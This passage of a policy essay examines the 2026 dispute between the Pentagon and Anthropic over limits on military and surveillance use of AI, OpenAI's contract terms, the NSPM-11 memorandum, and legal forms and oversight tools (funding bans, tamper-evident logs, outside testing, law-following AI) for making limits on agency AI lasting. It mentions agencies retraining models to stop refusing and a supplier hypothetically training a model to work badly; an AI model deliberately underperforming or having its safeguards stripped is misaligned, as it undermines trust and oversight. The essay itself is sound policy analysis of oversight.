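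The contract language that OpenAI published set weaker limits than its summary did. The weapons clause applied where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires only "appropriate" human judgment, so the clause added little. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it signed, so its limits would remain if those rules were later loosened. That protection is useful, but no court has tested it yet.

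After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their agreement a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. This gave OpenAI much of what Anthropic had asked for on data from brokers. They also agreed that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

OpenAI had just taken over Anthropic's customer when Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo, which the news site The Information published. But a safety layer that OpenAI runs itself could block a forbidden request, whereas Anthropic's software on classified systems only recorded a score. Outsiders would need to know what OpenAI's software blocks to tell which arrangement would have protected people better.

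In May the Pentagon signed its agreements with eight companies "for lawful operational use". The group again included OpenAI but not Anthropic. The full texts do not appear to be public, so it isn't clear whether OpenAI's earlier limits apply to this work, or whether Google or SpaceX asked for limits of their own.

### NSPM-11's terms for suppliers

In June Trump extended much of the Pentagon's position to all the security agencies through a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. The version the White House published contains three sets of terms for suppliers.

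Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent staff from using an AI system they depend on, or disable or degrade it. They must also ensure that no company can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers work as a subcontractor. Agency heads can end a contract for default, which means the company is at fault, or for convenience, which requires no fault. They can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, and must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

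Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their buying procedures so they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from "multiple vendors". They may also adapt open-source models or build their own.

Trump did not use the phrase "all lawful uses" in the memorandum. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the memorandum as requiring agencies to drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. That reading is plausible, but the text refers more narrowly to a company's *capability* to prevent use. Anthropic had no such capability on classified networks. Its bans were promises by the customer, and an agency lawyer could argue that such promises do not enable a company to prevent use.

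OpenAI's arrangement may fit the memorandum less well than Anthropic's did. OpenAI runs the safety software, which prevents a use when it blocks a request. Trained refusals raise a similar problem, because agencies must choose models that are "steerable", meaning that someone can shape their behaviour to pursue given objectives. An agency could approve both safeguards as part of the system it bought, but it could then presumably also ask for their removal.

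Together, the three sets of terms reduce any single company's leverage. A company that can't switch anything off can only threaten to withhold its next model, and an agency that already has two other suppliers can ignore that threat. The termination rule also makes refusing riskier, because a company in a dispute with one agency could lose its contracts with all of them. A later president could revoke the memorandum, but agencies would still have several suppliers competing with one another.

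### How easily an agency can replace a supplier

AI companies can block a military or intelligence use only if every adequate supplier refuses. Suppose each supplier has a 50% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that the use is blocked would be 50% with one supplier, 12.5% with three, and 0.4% with eight.

Some of the eight companies in the May agreements mainly provide chips or cloud computing. Arguably only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, were selling models in Claude's class that spring. The companies don't decide independently. Each knows that a rival will take the contract if it refuses, as happened after Google left Project Maven in 2018, and all of them saw what happened to Anthropic.

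Employees could push the other way. Staff at OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. If the few hundred people who can build the best models all firmly objected, a new supplier would struggle to hire the staff it needed. There is little sign of such an objection so far, since both companies signed in May.

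A refusal is even harder to enforce when the model can be downloaded. Once an agency has a copy, the developer can't see how the agency uses it or take it back, and the agency's engineers can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. A licence may forbid military use, but the developer would struggle to detect a breach on a secret network. Some developers have lifted such restrictions themselves. In November 2024, Meta exempted US national security agencies from its ban on military use of its Llama models.

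The best downloadable models are some months behind the best closed ones, and many are Chinese, which makes them awkward for the Pentagon to use. If all its suppliers refused, an agency would have to accept an older or weaker model for a while. An older model is probably good enough for sorting bought location data into profiles, but it might not be for finding flaws in well-defended software.

Mythos suggests that an unusually capable model gives its maker some leverage. If the reports about the NSA are right, an agency inside the Pentagon wanted the model enough to use it while the department was removing Claude. Anthropic's terms are not public, so the episode shows that the government can set aside a dispute, but not that the company got its two bans. Such an advantage also tends to disappear within months as rivals catch up.

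### Should a company be able to refuse?

Hegseth made a democratic argument against Anthropic's bans. He wrote that the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove Trump's party from office, but they don't choose who runs Anthropic. If companies could choose which lawful operations to support, a supplier could stop an elected president from keeping a campaign promise.

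In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Whatever the merits of the attack, Musk had more say over it than any voter did. Michael feared something similar from Anthropic. He said the company's leaders told him at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans.

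In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders if it keeps control over lawful uses after the sale.

Anthropic's defenders can accept most of this. Unlike Musk, who controlled the satellites, Anthropic could not have stopped an operation even if it had known about one. It stated its conditions openly, told the customer to go elsewhere if it disliked them, and promised to keep Claude available during the change. Companies often turn down customers, and the government would have had more cause for complaint if Anthropic had agreed to the clause and then trained Claude to work badly. The real-time approval that Michael described would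 have been a serious intrusion, but Lin found no evidence that the company sought any control over operations beyond its usage policies.

Amodei's two objections also deserve different treatment. His objection that the model isn't reliable enough for weapons is expert advice, like an aircraft maker's maximum load, and the Pentagon can test the model and disagree. His objection to surveillance was political, and a company has no special authority on political questions. Allowing one supplier to refuse to help a Republican president watch Americans would mean allowing another to refuse to help a Democratic president arm an ally.

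"Lawful" is not a good enough limit when the law is out of date, unclear or secret. The law on buying data is out of date because agencies still don't need a warrant, so Parnell's statement that mass surveillance is illegal offers no protection if government lawyers don't count the analysis of bought data as surveillance. The law may also be secret, like the surveillance court's ruling of March 2026, in which case a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" can't know what it has agreed to. The executive can also change some of the rules on its own, including the directive on autonomous weapons.

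Companies have no right to make law, even when the existing law is weak. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argues that Congress should draw the line and asks lawmakers to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into the next defence and intelligence bills. Congress is plainly the right body to do this, but it has still not banned the purchase of such data, so for now the only limits on that practice are the ones companies set.

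On balance, a company should be free to refuse before it signs a contract, but should not be able to interrupt a system that soldiers already rely on. A refusal is easiest to justify when the agency has other suppliers, which is also when it achieves the least. If only one company had the model the agency needed, its refusal would be effective, but Hegseth's objection would be much stronger.

### What voters and Congress learned

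The dispute drew public attention to a decision that the Pentagon would normally have made in private. Hegseth had published his rule on lawful-use clauses in January, but few people read procurement policy. By March, people following the news knew that the department was insisting on the right to use AI for anything legal, and that one supplier thought this could allow mass surveillance.

The lawsuits revealed more than Congress had received through official channels. Because the government filed its whole record publicly, anyone can read Michael's memo and much of his correspondence with Amodei, and learn how the Pentagon tests a model and how little a supplier can see. Before excluding a supplier under the older law, the defence secretary must explain to several committees which milder measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation.

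Legislators proposed limits on both subjects within months, and the Senate's defence bill would require human control of autonomous weapons. The dispute probably helped put these subjects on the agenda, but so did the war with Iran, and their effects are hard to separate. Voters had eight months to react before the midterms, but military AI was still not a main campaign theme.

The public also learned only what the Pentagon wanted permission to do. Anthropic could not see how staff used Claude, so it could not have reported any misuse. Agencies may never have intended any, but someone would need the logs to find out whether it occurred.

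Other companies may be slower to object publicly. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and she accepted that the measures could discourage public debate. The termination rule in NSPM-11 gives suppliers another reason to settle disagreements with the government privately, or to sign contracts without raising them.

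## How to make limits on agency AI survive the next election

A limit on agency AI is most useful when the people in power dislike it, so it has to survive an election that its supporters lose. Whether it survives depends on who must agree to undo it, what happens if nobody acts, whether a breach becomes visible, and who can enforce it. An agency needs no one's agreement to get around a company's refusal, because it can change suppliers on its own.

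### Four properties of a lasting limit

Political scientists call a person or body that must agree before a policy can change a "veto player". In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) counts three for American legislation: the House, the Senate and the president, whose veto two-thirds of both chambers can override. A policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart. The president was the only veto player for NSM-25, so it lost its protection when Biden left office.

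An extra veto player adds nothing if it accepts every change that the others accept. Suppose a memorandum lets an agency waive a safeguard only if the defence secretary and the attorney general both sign. The president appoints and can dismiss both, so the second signature offers little protection, and a judge's would offer more.

A limit written into a statute normally stays in force until Congress repeals it, while a ban in a yearly spending bill ends unless Congress renews it. Congress can also put a sunset clause on an agency's power, so that the power ends if Congress does nothing, as happened with the collection of phone records in 2015.

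Even a rule that is hard to repeal does little if an agency can break it unseen. Anyone who sees a breach needs the authority to stop it, a reason to object and a job that the offender can't take away.

### One rule in five legal forms

*AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) warns that commercial language models give the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could turn on Americans. One rule that would address this danger is "no bulk analysis of purchased data about Americans with frontier AI without a court order". The table shows five forms this rule could take and how officials could undo each one.

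| Form | Who can undo it | Votes needed in Congress | How fast | If nobody acts | Would the public know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Agency and supplier together, or the agency alone by switching supplier | None | Days | Lasts as long as the contract | Only if one side publishes the change |
| Department directive | The head of the department | None | A day | Stays | Usually, but not if a waiver is secret |
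| Presidential memorandum | The president | None | A day | Stays | Usually, but not if the change is in a secret annex |
| Statute | House, Senate and president | 218 in the House and 60 in the Senate; 290 and 67 over a veto | Months or years | Stays | Yes for a repeal, no for a secret reinterpretation |
| Yearly funding ban | House, Senate or president, by refusing to renew it | None, if it simply lapses | By 30 September, the end of the budget year | Lapses | Usually, but not if an exception is secret |

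OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon already has a version of this term, a ban on domestic surveillance that covers bought data. The two sides added the ban within three days of announcing their deal, and they could weaken it just as quickly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes an admission that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could undercut the ban. If an agency buys the locations of every phone near a foreign embassy to look for spies, it can say that it collected the Americans' data incidentally. Enforcement is also weak. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company's remedy for a breach is to end the contract, and that its own safety software lets it check for breaches. But a list of map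 coordinates does not show that an agency bought it. An article in Lawfare calls this approach "regulation by contract" and finds it flexible but deeply inadequate.

A directive reaches more suppliers. Hegseth gave his officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts, according to R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Another defence secretary could add the purchased-data rule to contracts just as fast, and a successor could remove it. Such a directive would cover the National Security Agency but not the CIA or the FBI.

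A presidential memorandum could cover all of them, but a president may be able to depart from it without telling anyone. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse revealed part of a Justice Department opinion on executive orders. The department's lawyers had concluded that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it, and need not issue a new order. The same reasoning presumably applies to memoranda.

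A president also can't expand a court's jurisdiction. Obama could have the surveillance court approve searches of phone records in 2014 because it already supervised that programme, but it has no role in reviewing data that agencies buy. Unless Congress gives it one, the words "without a court order" would either create a complete ban or lead officials to replace the judge with one of their own lawyers.

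A statute could create the court procedure, set penalties and let people sue. Its main weakness is that the government can stretch its wording, as it did when it read "relevant" to cover everyone's phone records. Tsebelis expects judges and bureaucrats to gain freedom when politicians can't agree on new laws, so the veto players who protect a statute from repeal also make it hard to correct a bad reading of it. Congress would need to define "bulk" with a number, such as the records of more than 100 people. It would also need to cover contractors, or an agency could have a company analyse the data and buy only the finished profiles.

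A funding ban is easier to pass because Congress can attach it to a must-pass spending bill. But its supporters have to get it renewed every year. If the chance of renewal were 90% each year (an invented figure), the ban would have a 43% chance of surviving eight renewals (0.9⁸). Renewal can become routine, though. Congress has renewed the Hyde Amendment, which restricts federal funding of abortion, for more than 45 years.

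### The Boland Amendments

In the 1980s, Congress used funding bans against Ronald Reagan's secret programme to back the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. The bans took their name from Edward Boland, the Democratic chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. In December 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 to stop the CIA and the Pentagon from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua".

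The wording left a loophole. The Contras' only goal was to topple the Sandinistas, according to the congressional investigators' report, *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987). But the administration argued that it could help them as long as the United States itself did not share that goal. The House had rejected a stricter version that depended on the rebels' aims. OpenAI's contract has a similar problem, because whether the ban applies depends on a purpose that officials themselves describe.

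In April 1984 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the CIA's director how senators could back Reagan's policy when "we don't know what the hell he is doing", as the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* (2022) recounts. That October Congress barred the CIA, the Pentagon and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from directly or indirectly supporting the Contras' war.

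The CIA ordered its staff to stop, and officials at the National Security Council, which advises the president on security, took over. Oliver North, a Marine officer on the council's staff, raised money for the Contras. He also secretly sold arms to Iran and diverted money from the sales to the Contras, according to *More Details of the Iran Contra Scandal*.

Government lawyers disagreed about whether the ban covered the council's staff. The Justice Department thought it did, and the president's Intelligence Oversight Board thought it did not, according to a White House memo in the Reagan Library's *Iran/Arms Transaction* folder. The board conceded that North might be covered, because the Pentagon paid his salary. A chart in the same folder notes that Congress had restricted the use of funds, "not conduct" in general.

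The administration hid the breach for two years, so it never had to persuade Congress to repeal the ban. Investigators found that nobody in the administration had publicly claimed that the council's staff were exempt before the inquiry began. A court-appointed prosecutor charged fourteen people, but President George H. W. Bush pardoned six of them in December 1992, after losing re-election.

Funding bans have a better record against open wars. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Use of Funding Cutoffs Since 1970* found them much more effective than the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law meant to limit a president's use of troops. When Congress cut off money for combat in Indochina in August 1973, reporters could see whether American aircraft were still bombing Cambodia, but they had no such way to tell whether an analyst was still running a forbidden search.

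AI may also make spending limits less effective. North needed weapons and aircraft, which are expensive. An analyst who already has a salary, a dataset and access to a model could break the purchased-data rule at almost no extra cost. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. A funding ban would therefore have to cover salaries, as Boland said his did, and any analysis that a company provides for free.

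### Total Information Awareness

John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, was one of the fourteen people charged, though an appeals court overturned his convictions. In 2002 he returned to government to run Total Information Awareness (TIA) at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. His office developed tools to search government databases and Americans' personal records for signs of terrorist plots, which makes TIA a close precedent for using frontier AI to analyze purchased data.

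Congress first required the administration to submit a detailed report on TIA by 20 May 2003 or risk losing the program's funding, a condition that the Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* calls the Wyden amendment. The administration delivered the report, but that September Congress ended TIA's funding and closed Poindexter's office. Republicans held the House, the Senate and the White House, so this limit did not need a change of majority.

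Congress's ban on the TIA data-mining programme covered "any successor program" in any federal department. But the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003) also exempts certain "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence, which Congress described only in a classified annex. Agencies could use those tools in lawful military operations abroad, or for intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens. Secrecy News' *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (2003) reported that same week that a similar data-mining programme was continuing.

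National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) reported that two of TIA's most important parts had moved to a research group at NSA headquarters, under the new names Basketball and Topsail. Much of the work continued under the same contracts. An employee of one contractor had reminded colleagues that TIA "has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion". The new sponsor may have dropped or scaled back the prototype's privacy-protection technology, so Congress may have weakened the safeguards while leaving the search tools in place.

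Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the effort against TIA, asked intelligence officials at a public hearing in February 2006 whether its projects were continuing elsewhere. The directors of national intelligence and the FBI said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who had recently run the NSA, would answer only in closed session.

Much of this was probably legal, unlike North's operation, because Congress had written the exemption. The ban ended the DARPA programme, and its limits may have kept the surviving tools away from Americans' data, though outsiders cannot check. Drafters of the purchased-data rule should define the forbidden activity rather than name a programme, and they should publish the scope of every exception.

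### Proposals to make AI use visible

Several current proposals would make breaches easier to see or harder to commit. The table shows how an administration could weaken each one without a repeal, assuming Congress has put them all into statute. It leaves out repeal because that would take the same votes for every proposal.

| Proposal | How an administration could weaken it | If nobody acts | What becomes visible | Who can enforce it |
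|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories and incident reports | File late, classify or leave things out | Reports stop, and readers notice | Which tools exist and how they fail | Congress, by withholding money |
| Tamper-evident records | Use a system that keeps no log | Records accumulate | Who asked a model for what | Whoever may inspect the log |
| Outside testing | Cut the tester's staff | Untested use continues, unless a pass is compulsory | Errors and missing safeguards | The tester, if it can block use |
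| Protected channels for staff | Dismiss the person who receives complaints | Staff stay silent | Breaches that staff witness | Inspectors and committees |
| Expiry dates | Claim another legal power | The power ends | The case for renewal | Congress, by doing nothing |
| AI trained to refuse | Retrain or replace the model | Refusals continue | Little, unless someone logs them | The system's operator |

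Agencies will object to inventories because a list of tools could help an enemy. Congress could keep the names secret and publish only numbers, as the intelligence agencies already do for Section 702 targets. For the purchased-data rule, three numbers would be enough: how many datasets about Americans the agencies bought, how many they analysed in bulk with AI, and how many court orders they obtained. If they reported forty analyses and no court orders, readers would know they had broken the rule. But the president controls most classification and could hide even the totals, which is one reason Guariglia wants Congress to write its own rules for classified information.

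Staff may not file incident reports if they expect to be punished for them. Since 1976, pilots who promptly report unintentional violations have had limited protection from penalties. Similar protection could work for honest mistakes with AI, as long as it didn't cover deliberate misuse. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 proposes a repository for failures of military AI, but agencies would also need to report cases in which a model worked properly on a forbidden task.

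Tamper-evident records need some explanation. Each time someone uses a model, the system records the request and computes a short digital fingerprint from that entry and the fingerprint before it:

fₙ = H(eₙ, fₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the new entry, fₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a function whose output changes unpredictably if anyone alters a single character of its input. An official who rewrites entry 500 therefore changes every later fingerprint. If the surveillance court keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint each day, an inspector can detect the change.

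A complete log of an agency's questions would be a valuable target for spies. But the log can stay on the agency's secure network, since only the fingerprints need to leave, and nobody could practically recover the questions from them. To detect whether somebody used a second, unlogged copy of the model, which can't be done from the fingerprints, inspectors would have to compare the log with the agency's computers and contracts.

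Outside testing takes time, and an agency may want a new model within weeks, but much of the testing can be automated. For example, a tester could load records of fictional Americans, label them as purchased data and check whether the system requires a court order before analysing them. The tester's budget would also need protection from cuts like those at the Pentagon's test office.

Agency employees can already take urgent complaints to an inspector general, who passes them through the agency's leadership to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump for weeks. A direct channel to the intelligence committees would bypass agency leadership. Agencies may fear more leaks, but committee staff with security clearances can lawfully receive secrets, and employees with a channel they trust have less reason to go to a reporter. The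 channel will matter less if AI leaves agencies with few employees to use it.

### Expiry dates for AI powers

Agencies generally use AI under their existing authority to collect and analyse information, so there is no separate AI power that Congress could let lapse. To set an expiry date, Congress would first have to prohibit a use and then permit it temporarily. For instance, the purchased-data rule could be permanent, while any exception for counterterrorism ended after two years.

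Agencies could then lose a useful tool because of an unrelated dispute, as the fight over Bill Pulte's appointment showed in June 2026. A fixed period for winding down existing work would reduce that risk. The lapse of Section 702 may also have helped. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) argues that it gave Congress time to close the loopholes, without a deadline pushing members towards an unchanged renewal.

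### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law. It focuses on agents that can do computer work as well as human experts, and so could break the law just as skillfully. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains, the proposal draws on the law of agency, which has long assumed that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves, so an employee can't excuse a crime by saying that the boss ordered it.

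O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want someone to verify that AI agents obey the law before government agencies entrust them with public power. The check would have to include orders to break the law. A model that refused such orders could enforce a limit at the moment of use, before any court or committee learned of the order.

Existing law may be a poor guide for AI, though. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale, and that legal ideas such as intent are hard to apply to AI. For example, an analyst reading a few purchased records does limited harm, while a model could use such data to profile millions of people. Current law generally lets agencies buy the data for either purpose, so a law-following model would have no clear reason to refuse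 to do the profiling.

Proponents can reply that Congress should fix the law and that developers should limit refusals to clear violations. In doubtful cases, the model could stop and request a lawyer's written approval, which the system would log. That would leave the decision with a person who can be questioned later. A determined president could still order agencies to retrain or replace the model.

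A lock on the data would enforce the purchased-data rule more dependably than a trained refusal, because the model wouldn't have to recognise purchased records. The database could stay closed until the system receives a court order with the court's digital signature, which software can check without interpreting any law. Staff could still copy the data before the lock was in place, so inspectors would need to look for other copies.

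### Binding later voters

A limit that survives elections also binds later voters who want to repeal it. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated that every law should expire after 19 years. Suppose voters respond to a terrorist attack in 2031 by electing a president and majorities in both chambers who have promised to let agencies use AI to search purchased data. If 41 senators can block repeal of the ban on such searches, the side that lost the election keeps its policy.

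Limits that are hard to repeal are also hard to update, which is a drawback especially for a technology that changes quickly. A ban on "frontier AI" written in 2027 might cover ordinary office software by 2031. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes a common view in political science that countries with more veto players keep their commitments better but adapt more slowly.

But voters who want *more* limits face the same obstacle today. The House's 2024 bill to restrict data purchases never passed the Senate, so the agencies kept the power to buy data. Veto players protect whatever policy exists. Tsebelis notes that people tend to value stability when they like the current policy and change when they don't.

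Rules that let the public see what agencies do have a stronger claim to outlast an election than rules that fix policy, because later voters need that information whatever policy they prefer. A duty to publish how often agencies carry out bulk analysis, unlike a ban on it, leaves the choice of policy to whoever wins the next election and helps voters judge that choice. In Schneier on Security's *AI in Government*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that public scrutiny "helps bind present and future governments".

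A duty to publish sometimes decides policy too, because revealing a secret method can make it useless. Disclosure also protects a minority only if enough other people object, and a majority might approve of an agency profiling a religious group. Democracies deliberately limit majorities in such cases. Limits on profiling opposition candidates deserve similar protection, because voters can't freely replace a government that spies on its rivals.

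Congress can write most other limits so that later voters can lift them, but only through an open decision. The Boland ban of October 1984 worked this way. From the end of February 1985, Reagan could ask Congress to restore military aid to the Contras by reporting why he thought it was necessary. He did so that April. The Senate agreed by 53 votes to 46, but the House refused by 248 to 180. North's secret operation therefore bypassed a decision that elected representatives had just made.

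The purchased-data rule could include a similar procedure, with a guaranteed vote by simple majority in each chamber and a two-year limit on any exception. The duty to publish the numbers would continue during the exception. A new government could then have the programme it promised, and voters would know how much the agencies had used it before the next election.
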